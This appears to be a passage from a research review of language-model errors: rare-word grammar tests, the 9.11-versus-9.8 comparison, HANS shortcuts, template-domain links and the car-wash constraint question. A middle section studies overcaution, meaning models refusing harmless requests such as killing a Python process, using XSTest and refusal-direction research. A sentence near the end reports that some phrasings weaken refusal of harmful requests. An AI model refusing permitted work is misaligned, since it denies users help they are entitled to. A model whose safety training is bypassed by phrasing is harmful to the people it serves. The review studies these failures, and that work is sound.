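They scored models in three ways. The main method was *BLiMP*'s own comparison of sentence probabilities. With it, the accuracy of seven models without instruction tuning fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the most common words to the rarest. Second, they made the same comparison after adding a statement before each sentence saying that it is grammatically acceptable, which reduced the average loss from 1.5 points to 0.8. Third, they asked the models whether each sentence is acceptable and compared the probabilities of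 "Yes". The table shows some of the largest changes with this third method, averaged over six of the models.

| Construction | What the model needs to know | Accuracy with common words | Change with the rarest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Himself" or "herself" referring to the nearest subject | The gender of a noun | 90.5% | −17.9 points |
| Passive with "by" | Whether a verb takes an object | 91.4% | −15.1 points |
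| Verb used without an object | Whether a verb allows this | 87.0% | −14.4 points |
| Agreement across a relative clause | Singular and plural endings | 82.3% | +5.0 points |
| Question word standing for a subject | Where the sentence has a gap | 80.2% | +6.3 points |

Accuracy fell most where the right answer depends on the properties of a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because people readjust things but do not flounce them. A model that generally handles the English passive correctly can still get this pair wrong if it has learned little about "flounce". Another pair depends on the fact that a bhikkhuni, a Buddhist nun, is a woman. Subject-verb agreement usually requires no such information, because the endings are visible in the sentence.

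The models that fail on passives with rare verbs are right about 91% of the time when the verbs are common, so their errors more likely reflect missing knowledge about the rare verbs than a broad problem with passives. This evidence is indirect, because White and Arase did not test what each model knows about each verb. If a model that accepts "weren't flounced" also accepts "she flounced the curtain", the gap is in its knowledge of the verb. If it rejects the second sentence, the problem is more likely in how it handles the passive.

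Rare words also helped in some cases. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", "has" must agree with "lieutenant", but "sergeants have" sounds more natural than "sergeants has". Relative clauses like this one lowered accuracy by a median of 24.3 points with common words and 17.1 points with the rarest. White and Arase suggest that rare words remove a misleading link between neighbouring words, so the answer depends on the word endings. If so, some apparent failures of agreement come from narrow associations between common words.

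The size of these effects depends on the scoring method. For verbs used without an object, accuracy fell by 14.4 points when White and Arase asked the models about acceptability, but by only 1.6 points when they compared sentence probabilities. With the second method, though, the models were right only 67% of the time even with common words, so they had less accuracy to lose.

Unclear sentences also seem to account for about a third of the decline on the contrasts chosen because models got worse. On these contrasts, people who picked a sentence were right 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of three people chose the intended sentence, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

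### Why models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In July 2024, several chat assistants, including GPT-4o, said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, according to TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024). Assistants from Baidu and Tencent answered correctly. Later studies often compare 9.11 with 9.8 instead.

A popular explanation for why models say 9.11 is larger than 9.8 is that they treat the numbers as dates or Bible verses, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 11 comes after verse 8. This explanation goes back to *Monitor* (2024), in which Meng, Huang, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, looked at which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were active when it made this mistake. Many had descriptions involving dates, the attacks of 11 September 2001 or Bible verses. When the researchers switched off a set of these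 neurons, the model gave the right answer.

The intervention corrected the error, which makes this better evidence than there is for the "cryptographic keys" feature. But the neuron descriptions were generated automatically, and a neuron labelled "Bible verses" may respond to any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark, including software versions and section numbers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these neurons contribute to the error than that the model is treating 9.11 as a verse.

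A blog post, *LLM arithmetic* (2025), takes it as settled that the models mistake the numbers for dates or verses, and predicts that marking the question as mathematical should help. It reports that every model the author tried could calculate 3.9 − 3.11 when he wrote it in TeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, even if the model failed on the plain version. TechNode had earlier reported that ChatGPT and Kimi corrected themselves once users added "in terms of numerical value". These results suggest that the models can do the comparison and that context affects whether they do. They don't favour the explanation based on dates or verses over one based on software versions, because a mathematical cue should help in either case.

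Another explanation is tokenisation. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a model splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", compares the last token with the final "9" of 9.9, and ranks 9.11 higher because 11 is larger than 9. This would be a broad mechanism that should cause errors whenever the smaller number has more digits after the point.

Sandoval (*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, 2025) tested five such pairs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in a question-and-answer format. The table compares the results with what each explanation predicts. A pair counts as possible dates if each number could be read as a month and a day.

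| Pair | Comparing the last tokens predicts | Reading the numbers as dates predicts | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Error | Error | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Error | Error | Right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Error | No error | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Error | Error | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Error | Error | Wrong |

Neither explanation fits all five pairs. If the model were comparing the last tokens, it would get all five wrong, but it got only two wrong. The date explanation is right about three pairs but wrongly predicts errors on the pairs with 8.12 and 3.25. Both pairs the model got wrong contain ".11", so the errors could come from a much narrower association, but two pairs are too few to show that. The order of the numbers also varies, so position could affect the answers.

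Sandoval also reports that the model's answer to the original question depends on the format of the prompt. It was wrong in the question-and-answer format and nearly always wrong in the model's standard chat format, but right when the question was followed by just "Answer:". Copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful format into the failing one corrected the answer. He concludes that only even-numbered heads compare numbers, and that copying any eight of them is enough to correct the answer.

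There are good reasons to doubt this conclusion. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily, and nothing in a transformer's design gives even-numbered heads a special role. The 1,000 trials behind the main result all repeat one question, with the model always choosing its most probable token, so they amount to a single observation. The repair worked on only one of the two pairs that failed.

The paper is also inconsistent. It reports that single heads never repair the error, but one of its figures gives every even-numbered head a 100% success rate when used alone. It claims to have tested every combination of even-numbered heads 50 times, but puts the total at more than 3,000 trials. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from sixteen, so that group size alone would take 643,500 trials. In a comparison of other models, it gives error rates such as 95% and 25% from ten runs each, although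 ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%. An appendix even lists the question-and-answer format as the one that works.

The claims about attention heads therefore deserve little confidence until someone reproduces them. The dependence on format is more plausible, because the rewordings in TechNode's report and the TeX example both support it. However, all of this evidence comes from a small number of prompts.

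Other research tests whether models represent the size of a number at all. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six models to judge how similar pairs of whole numbers are. Their judgements reflected both how close the numbers are in value and how many digits must change to turn one into the other. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent numbers digit by digit and not as a single value. A model that relies on digits has to work out which ones to line up, and it could get this wrong when comparing 9.8 and 9.11.

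Models seem to represent at least the approximate size of numbers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained probes on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Mistral 7B, a probe estimated the value of a number with a typical error of about 2.3%. Ranking two numbers by these estimates was no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. The numbers 9.8 and 9.11 differ by under 8%, so if the same limit applies to them, an approximate representation of size would not be enough to tell which is larger.

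A different probe, trained to identify the larger of two numbers directly, was right 93.5 to 98.9% of the time. When Yuchi and colleagues asked the models themselves, they answered only 50 to 70% of the questions correctly. These questions mixed two notations, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?". The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. These results are evidence against a general inability to compare numbers, but they do not explain the error on 9.8 and 9.11, which are in the same notation.

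With mixed notation, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B nearly always chose the second number, whatever its size. Training the models on the task raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and to 95% when the training also rewarded a clearer internal signal of which number was larger. This suggests that the signal affects the answer, although Yuchi and colleagues did not alter it directly while a model was answering.

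A blog post, *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, describes a similar gap for plain decimals in Gemma 2 2B. A trained probe found the correct comparison 80 to 90% of the time in the layers just before the last, and the post concludes that the last layer corrupts it. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a probe can find information that the model does not use.

The error on 9.8 and 9.11 is real, and in at least some models it depends on context. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the neurons Transluce identified appear to contribute to it. The explanation that dates and Bible verses cause the error is still a hypothesis. A good test would use pairs such as 412.8 and 412.11, which can't be dates and can't be verses because no book of the Bible has 412 chapters. If a model makes as many errors on these pairs as on 9.8 and 9.11, neither dates nor verses can be the main cause. Software version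 numbers still could be, so the test should also include the same pairs with units, such as metres, that rule out a version number.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

Chat assistants are trained to refuse harmful requests, but they sometimes refuse harmless ones. For example, an assistant might refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. The refusal could come from a narrow association between the word "kill" and refusing, or from a general tendency to refuse any request that seems even slightly risky.

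Röttger, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) wrote *XSTest* to measure these false refusals. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with a second, harmless meaning, figurative language, and questions about historical events. Another 200 prompts are unsafe contrasts, which have similar wording but which a model should refuse. The difference between the refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts is analogous to selectivity, and false refusals are analogous to over-activation.

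Llama 2 with its standard instructions refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 22% in part. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to excessive sensitivity to certain words. The contrasts between safe and unsafe versions of a prompt provide some support, since a model that refuses both has failed to take account of what differs between them. But the two versions may share a topic and a sentence pattern as well as an alarming word, and a generally cautious model would also refuse both.

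A more direct test is to replace the alarming word without changing the request's meaning. If a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a Python process but explains how to "stop" one, the refusal depends on the word. If it refuses both, the cause must be something else, such as a general reluctance to give technical instructions. Testing both words in harmful and harmless requests would also show whether the word has the same effect in each.

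An error can involve both a word-specific trigger and a general process inside the model. Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models. In each they found a direction in the residual stream associated with refusing, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests. This is evidence of a broad mechanism that many different requests can activate, but it does not show whether a single word might have been enough to activate it in a particular case.

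Zhao, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in the models' activations that represents whether a request is harmful and another that represents refusing. Strengthening the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of whether the request was harmful.

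The word "kill" could therefore cause a false refusal in two ways. It might lead the model to represent the request as harmful, or it might activate refusal directly while the model still represents the request as harmless. The interventions show that either route can produce a refusal, but not which one a given word triggers. Researchers could test this by measuring both directions on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they use "kill" or "stop". If the harmfulness signal stays low for "kill" and only the refusal signal rises, the error is probably in a link between the word and refusal, not in how the model interprets the request.

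## Errors that follow sentence structure instead of meaning

A model can also make the same mistake on many sentences that share a sentence pattern but no unusual word. A pattern covers far more prompts than a phrase like "the keys", so an error tied to a pattern lies closer to the broad end of the scale. A pattern is also harder to isolate as a cue, because it always occurs with particular words, and those words may be the real cue.

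### HANS and the shared-word shortcut

An early test of this kind concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models got such pairs right only because every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. If the premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge", it no longer implies the hypothesis, but a model that relies on shared words will still predict that it does, because the words haven't changed.

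The tests covered three versions of this shortcut, each a special case of the one before. With the lexical overlap shortcut, the model accepts any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. With the subsequence shortcut, it accepts any unbroken run of those words, so it accepts "The actor danced" as following from "The doctor near the actor danced". With the constituent shortcut, it accepts any complete grammatical unit from the premise, so it accepts "The artist slept" as following from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

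The usual training set, MNLI, favours all three shortcuts. Of its 392,702 pairs, 2,158 fit the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. For the constituent shortcut, the counts are 1,004 and 58. About half of the 261 pairs have a negation only in the premise, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a separate shortcut for negation and still rely on lexical overlap.

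McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates. The shortcuts give the right answer on only half of the pairs. The nouns and verbs combine plausibly in either order, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. Every verb occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction, so errors are unlikely to come from unfamiliar verbs.

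Four models trained on MNLI, including the early transformer BERT, almost always correctly labelled the HANS pairs in which the premise implies the hypothesis. On the other half of HANS, where the premise does not imply the hypothesis, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. Always answering "yes" would produce similar scores on HANS, but it would not explain BERT's 84% accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, which have three possible answers.

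But the shortcut does not explain all of BERT's answers. BERT was always wrong about whether sentences like "The doctor saw the lawyer" imply that the lawyer saw the doctor, but it was right 49% of the time about whether a sentence implies a clause that follows "if" or a similar word in it. A model that used only shared words would answer yes in both cases and always be wrong.

BERT can tell subjects from objects well enough to handle verb agreement, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. When they added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, most of the models did very well on the test. But the added data could also teach a new shortcut. In one experiment, this data included passive premises that do not imply the hypothesis but none that do. BERT then got every example wrong in which a passive premise did imply the hypothesis, probably because it had learned to answer "not implied"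 whenever the premise was passive.

### Later models on HANS

BERT still fails the test after ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports accuracies of 9.5, 1.4 and 5.3% on the non-implied pairs for the three shortcuts. One training method designed to discourage shortcuts raised these to 55, 19 and 35%.

Results for chat models vary much more. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight of them on HANS pairs and a balanced sample of MNLI pairs, sometimes with three worked examples first. The table shows some of the results. In the HANS columns, the first number is accuracy on implied pairs and the second is accuracy on non-implied pairs.

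| Model | Worked examples | MNLI pairs | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 86% | 97% / 100% | 96% / 74% | 97% / 80% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 49% | 54% / 96% | 58% / 74% | 49% / 76% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | None | 58% | 67% / 41% | 62% / 54% | 78% / 35% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Three | 58% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | Three | 36% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

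The results in the last two rows look alike but probably have different causes. ChatGLM3 was right on 36% of the MNLI pairs, close to the 33% a model would score by always giving the same answer, so its HANS results are not evidence that it responds to shared words. Llama 2 did much better than chance on MNLI, so it was not saying yes to everything, and a shortcut based on shared words is a more likely explanation for its HANS results. Mistral 7B made more errors on the implied pairs, the opposite of what the shortcut would cause.

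GPT-4 had no trouble with lexical overlap alone, but it got about a quarter of the cases wrong when consecutive words from a sentence formed a statement that the sentence didn't imply. Gemini-Pro made the same kind of error even when it wrote out its reasoning. It was told that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, and it concluded that the professor had recommended them.

Some evidence also comes from inside a model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identified attention heads in Gemma 3 1B that help connect a question word with the gap it fills. Amplifying their output by half raised the model's accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%. Both figures are close to chance, and a model that guesses could get the same overall score as one that always answers yes. None of these three studies tested the strongest models of 2025 or 2026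 on HANS.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

BERT's apparent rule about passives links a sentence pattern to an answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for a similar link between a syntactic template and a domain (a subject area such as geography). A model with such a link might give a geographical answer to a question phrased like a geography question, whatever its meaning.

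They illustrate the test with five versions of one question.

| Version | Prompt | Same template? | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | France |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | France |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | None |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | None |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | France |

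"Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has no meaning that could lead to "France". If a model gives that answer anyway, it must be responding to what remains of the original question, the template and the word "Paris". To separate the effects of these two, Shaib and colleagues also put the same names into templates from other domains. Accuracy should fall if the template matters and stay the same if "Paris" alone produces the answer.

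For the main experiment, the researchers trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements that each paired two names. The statements covered 17 relations, such as a place and its country or a person and their occupation. Each relation counted as a domain and had its own template. For countries, a statement would read "Catalonia is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Spain", and the model had to supply "Spain". They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the relation.

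The table gives the results for the versions of OLMo-2 tuned to follow instructions.

| Model size | Template from | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Same domain | 93% | 91% | 90% | 24% | 53% |
| 1B | Another domain | 42% | 40% | 41% | 25% | 44% |
| 7B | Same domain | 92% | 91% | 90% | 22% | 75% |
| 7B | Another domain | 51% | 43% | 49% | 27% | 63% |
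| 13B | Same domain | 94% | 93% | 93% | 13% | 84% |
| 13B | Another domain | 40% | 42% | 56% | 24% | 50% |

(The paper's text puts the 13B model's synonym and antonym scores at 92%, slightly below the figures in its table.)

Moving a pair of names to another domain's template lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points with the original wording. The largest model lost the most, and versions without instruction tuning lost about as much. So besides learning which names go together, the models had learned to depend on something in the prompts that differed between domains.

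Some wrong answers suggest how the unfamiliar prompt affected the model's output. The template for what kind of thing something is ended in "with its corresponding". When the prompt put Catalonia in that template, the 7B model answered "province" where the researchers expected "Spain". For Tarn-et-Garonne, a department of France, it answered "river". Both answers name a kind of thing, as the correct answers for that template did during training, although a common noun would be a natural word to follow "its corresponding" in any case.

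### Whether the template was the cue

Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning, mainly because the models did as well with antonyms as with synonyms. But the antonym prompt they give for countries, "Catalonia is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with", is a poor test of this. It replaces "have" with "lack" and "association" with "detachment", so the two reversals largely cancel out. A model that understood the prompt perfectly might well still answer "Spain".

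The disfluent prompts are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the template alone is not a sufficient cue. "Catalonia operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" has the same sequence of parts of speech as the original. If that sequence were enough, the 13B model should have scored close to 94% on such prompts, but it scored 13%. It scored higher, 24%, on nonsense that followed another domain's template.

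Using the right domain's template raised the 13B model's log-odds of a correct answer by 3.16 with the original wording but lowered them by 0.75 with random words. The interaction is about 3.9, so the benefit of a matching template depends on the words in it. Random words may disrupt the model enough to hide a smaller effect of the template. The 7B model, for example, completed one nonsense prompt with "days of its passage". The template may therefore still contribute to the answer, but it can't produce the answer alone.

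On disfluent prompts in the right domain, the instruction-tuned models in this experiment were correct only 13 to 24% of the time. Zewe overstates this result in a news article about the research, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, by writing that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense.

The small grammatical words are another possible cue. The antonym prompt for countries keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the original, while the disfluent one keeps only "to". A model that recognised prompts by these words would succeed on antonym prompts and fail on disfluent ones, as the OLMo-2 models did. A prompt such as "Catalonia is bleakly frozen to squeeze a purple happiness with" would help test this, because it keeps the grammatical words and the template but makes no sense.

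Results on the paraphrases also suggest that the models used cues other than the template. The 13B model was right on 84% of paraphrases from the right domain and only 50% of those from another. The template can't explain this gap, because neither set uses it. Distinctive words might explain it, since the paraphrase for countries still contains "a fundamental association". Most likely the models learned several cues that occurred together in training and could often answer when one was missing.

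Catalonia could be paired with a country, a continent or a capital, and the vague statements did not specify which. Only the form and wording of the prompt did, so relying on them was a good way to solve the training task, and training put little pressure on the models to learn anything else. Like other experiments that plant an association, this one shows what a model can learn, but not how often models learn such links from ordinary text, where each subject appears in many sentence patterns and each pattern is used for many subjects.

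Remembered pairs of names can't fully explain the models' results. Shaib and colleagues argue that a model relying on such memories, so that "Paris" leads to "France" in any sentence, would score well on every version of the prompt, including nonsense and templates from other domains. The OLMo-2 models did not. Such memories could still account for some of the correct answers in unfamiliar templates. It is also possible that the models remembered the pairs but could recall them only when a prompt resembled the training statements.

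### Tests on existing models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in four models they had not trained. They used four tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training data that presents each task in a fixed set of templates. Their main results cover Sentiment140, which involves classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and E-SNLI, a natural language inference task. OLMo-2 7B is the only one of the four models known to have been trained on both.

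The researchers did not know which inputs and templates had occurred together in training, so they inferred this from each model's answers. If a model answered an input correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, they counted the first group as in-domain and the second as cross-domain. They then rewrote the prompts in both groups. Each cell below gives in-domain accuracy followed by cross-domain accuracy.

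| Model | Task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | Sentiment140 | 85% / 48% | 46% / 33% | 15% / 14% | 59% / 24% |
| OLMo-2 7B | E-SNLI | 61% / 46% | 35% / 29% | 33% / 31% | 48% / 43% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Sentiment140 | 33% / 33% | 67% / 22% | 83% / 56% | 50% / 67% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | E-SNLI | 84% / 81% | 53% / 53% | 60% / 56% | 72% / 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sentiment140 | 100% / 44% | 50% / 44% | 25% / 44% | 88% / 67% |
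| GPT-4o-mini | E-SNLI | 53% / 22% | 58% / 41% | 63% / 50% | 16% / 6% |
| GPT-4o | Sentiment140 | 69% / 36% | 50% / 14% | 50% / 50% | 75% / 57% |
| GPT-4o | E-SNLI | 44% / 21% | 89% / 72% | 89% / 74% | 33% / 21% |

Three of the four models did worse on cross-domain prompts with synonyms in both tasks. But the researchers' grouping makes such a drop likely, because the cross-domain prompts are the ones a model has already got wrong. A prompt that fails will often fail again after a light rewording, perhaps just because it is unclear. OLMo-2 7B lost almost as much on Sentiment140 with paraphrases (35 points) as with synonyms (37 points), even though paraphrases do not keep the template.

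OLMo-2 7B also fails one of the study's criteria. A model that links templates to domains should do well on in-domain prompts even with antonyms or nonsense, but this one scored 46% with antonyms and 15% with nonsense on Sentiment140. Under the study's criteria, high scores with synonyms and low scores with antonyms and nonsense suggest that the model has linked particular words to a domain.

On E-SNLI, the domain made almost no difference to Llama-4-Maverick's scores, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorised answers. A model that compared the two sentences but made little use of the instruction could also produce these scores. On Sentiment140, Llama-4-Maverick lost 45 points with antonyms, lost nothing with synonyms and gained 17 with paraphrases. Its in-domain scores there are all multiples of one sixth and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth, so they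 may come from as few as six and nine prompts respectively.

GPT-4o did twice as well on E-SNLI with nonsense instructions as with synonyms. Reliance on the template can't explain the difference, since both versions use the same template. The scoring might explain it, because it searched the output for the correct label, so a reply that listed all three labels could have counted as correct.

Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because they do not know what data those models trained on, and they did not test reasoning models. They also found that some sentence patterns make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so safety training may not carry over to requests phrased in unfamiliar ways.

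## Failures to use an unstated fact: the car-wash question

The errors described so far come from something in the prompt, such as a word or sentence pattern. The car-wash question instead depends on the unstated fact that the car must be at the car wash.

The original post, about Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, appeared on the social network Mastodon on 15 February 2026. Jo reports that it drew 943 comments on the discussion site Hacker News. The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models, and Li and colleagues report that only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

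Jo sorted the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave under several sets of instructions. About 70% considered only distance, and about 20% added other reasons to walk, such as saving fuel. The remaining 10% or so stated that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

A correct answer of "drive" is also weak evidence, because the model may favour the safe option or its training data may have included the question and its answer.

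### Scoring both versions of a question

Selectivity, *S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R), detects this by comparing a model's choices with the constraint active and removed. To put it on the same scale as accuracy, Li and colleagues convert it into selective balanced accuracy:

*SBA* = (1 + *S*) / 2 = ½ (*p*(A) + 1 − *p*(R))

This is the accuracy a model would get on a test with equal numbers of active and removed versions. Most tests contain only active versions, so they report *p*(A). The difference between the two scores is:

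*p*(A) − *SBA* = ½ (*p*(R) − (1 − *p*(A))) = ½ (over-activation − under-activation)

On CORE-100, for example, GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action in 91.6% of its answers when the constraint was active and in 30.6% when it was removed. Its selectivity is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.610) / 2 = 0.805. A test with only active versions would therefore overstate its performance by 0.916 − 0.805 = 0.111. The formula gives the same result, since half the difference between over-activation (0.306) and under-activation (0.084) is 0.111.

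The ordinary score is too high whenever a model applies constraints wrongly more often than it misses them. The two scores agree when the errors are equally common, even if the model is poor. A model that misses 30% of constraints and wrongly applies 30% scores 0.70 on both.

### Changing the distance

To find out how the constraint combines with distance, Li and colleagues varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They tested seven open models: Qwen3 in four sizes, Qwen3.5-27B and two sizes of GPT-OSS. They ended each prompt with "Final:" and calculated the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" as the next word, instead of having the models write an answer. A positive score favours walking. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require the car.

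If the need for the car determined the answer, the curve of scores against distance would be flat and entirely below zero. If that need were only one consideration among others, the car-wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but be shifted towards driving.

The second pattern appeared in every model. Li and colleagues ran the test on three errands (the car wash, a petrol station and a tyre shop), and the correlation with the coffee curve was at least 0.80 in all 21 combinations of model and errand. On the car wash, the constraint moved the score towards driving by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 log-odds.

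| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Favours driving to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

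Even a shift of 2.0 multiplies the odds of driving by about 7, but six of the models still recommend walking at short distances because their preference for walking is larger than the shift.

Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant, but a high correlation does not establish that, because two curves with the same shape would correlate perfectly even if one were half the height of the other. In Qwen3-8B, the car wash lowers the score by 8.8 at 10 metres, compared with 4.9 on average. The tyre shop lowers it by 12.8 at 10 metres, compared with 3.2 on average. The constraint therefore flattens the curve somewhat, but not enough to make the model recommend driving at 10 metres.

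The mistake is that the recommendation changes to walking when the distance is short. A sloping curve alone is not a mistake, because someone who knows that the car has to be there could reasonably find the case for driving even clearer at 5 kilometres.

GPT-OSS-120B is the only model that favours driving to the car wash at every distance. Its car-wash curve still falls as the distance grows and correlates at 0.92 with its coffee curve. It gets the answer right because it has little preference for walking. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score is only +0.9, so a modest shift is enough to make it choose driving. Its car-wash result alone is weak evidence that it understands the constraint, because at the tyre shop, which requires the car just as much, the average shift is only 0.5 and the model favours walking at the shortest distances.

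The researchers also varied the distance for a different errand, bringing a large purchase home. They tested the six models that had recommended walking to the car wash in every phrasing. Four respected the constraint at every distance from 50 metres to 50 kilometres, and the other two did so at 83% and 75% of the distances. If these models simply linked short distances with walking, they should have failed here as well. The curves again resembled those for a similar errand without the constraint, so the models seem to weigh the considerations in much the same way. However, the constraint has a larger effect when an object is too heavy to carry than when a car has to be at the destination.

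A test with prices gave a similar result. Five of the six models rejected a cheaper business that could not provide the service, whatever the price. Li and colleagues also varied the time saved and the name of the business, but drew no conclusions from these two tests, in which the comparison curves never crossed from one answer to the other.

Blanking out the distance, making it vaguer or replacing it with 100 kilometres moved every model towards driving, which confirms that the distance contributes to the error. Changing the goal had smaller effects, and their direction varied. The size of the difference depends heavily on the replacement text. In Qwen3.5-27B, changing the distance had 9.2 times the effect of changing the goal when the new text reversed the meaning, but only 1.2 times the effect when the new text was vague.

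### Which constraints models miss

The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) tests whether models make this kind of error elsewhere. Its 500 prompts combine four kinds of misleading cue (nearness, speed, price and a suggestive name) with five kinds of constraint. In 142 of the prompts, the constraint applies but is not stated. Li and colleagues collected ten answers to each from 14 models. The table compares the results with those of ten models on CORE-100, whose scenarios fall into the same five groups.

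| Constraint | Example | HOB, active: correct | CORE-100, active: correct | CORE-100, removed: wrongly applied | CORE-100 selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% | 0.54 |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% | 0.72 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% | 0.78 |
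| Scope | The petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% | 0.78 |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% | 0.72 |

A **presence constraint** requires an object to be at the destination. On HOB, this was the hardest kind of constraint for 12 of the 14 models, with accuracy ranging from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-OSS-120B, which had favoured driving in all six phrasings of the car-wash question, got only 31.7% of these questions right when it wrote out its answers.

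The nearness cue may explain part of this. HOB never combines presence constraints with prices or suggestive names, and accuracy is lowest with the nearness cue, at 74.0% compared with 83.3% to 91.2% for the other three cues. Accuracy for each combination of cue and constraint would help separate the effect of the cue from that of the constraint.

In the 19 scenarios that had several versions, accuracy also rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the cue became weaker. This fits the results of the distance test, but it doesn't show that the models made more use of the constraint. In one example, the strong cue is a car wash 50 metres away and the weak cue is one about 2 miles away. Driving 2 miles is sensible even for someone who doesn't need the car there. Neither version says that the speaker wants the car washed, so the intended answer is open to dispute at 50 metres.

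*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) also found that presence constraints are hard for models. One of its 20 categories of trick question tests them, for example by asking whether to walk or sail to the dock where a boat needs repairs. The eight models averaged 40.0% on this category, tied for the lowest of any category. It has only five questions, so the figure is imprecise. None of the questions has a version with the constraint removed, so the correct answers could come from a preference for the less convenient option.

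CORE-100 includes both versions. Models chose between two labelled options, seven times for each version, and a program read the choice.

| Model | Active: correct | Removed: wrongly applied | Selectivity | Active presence constraints: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 | 100% |
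| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 | 60% |
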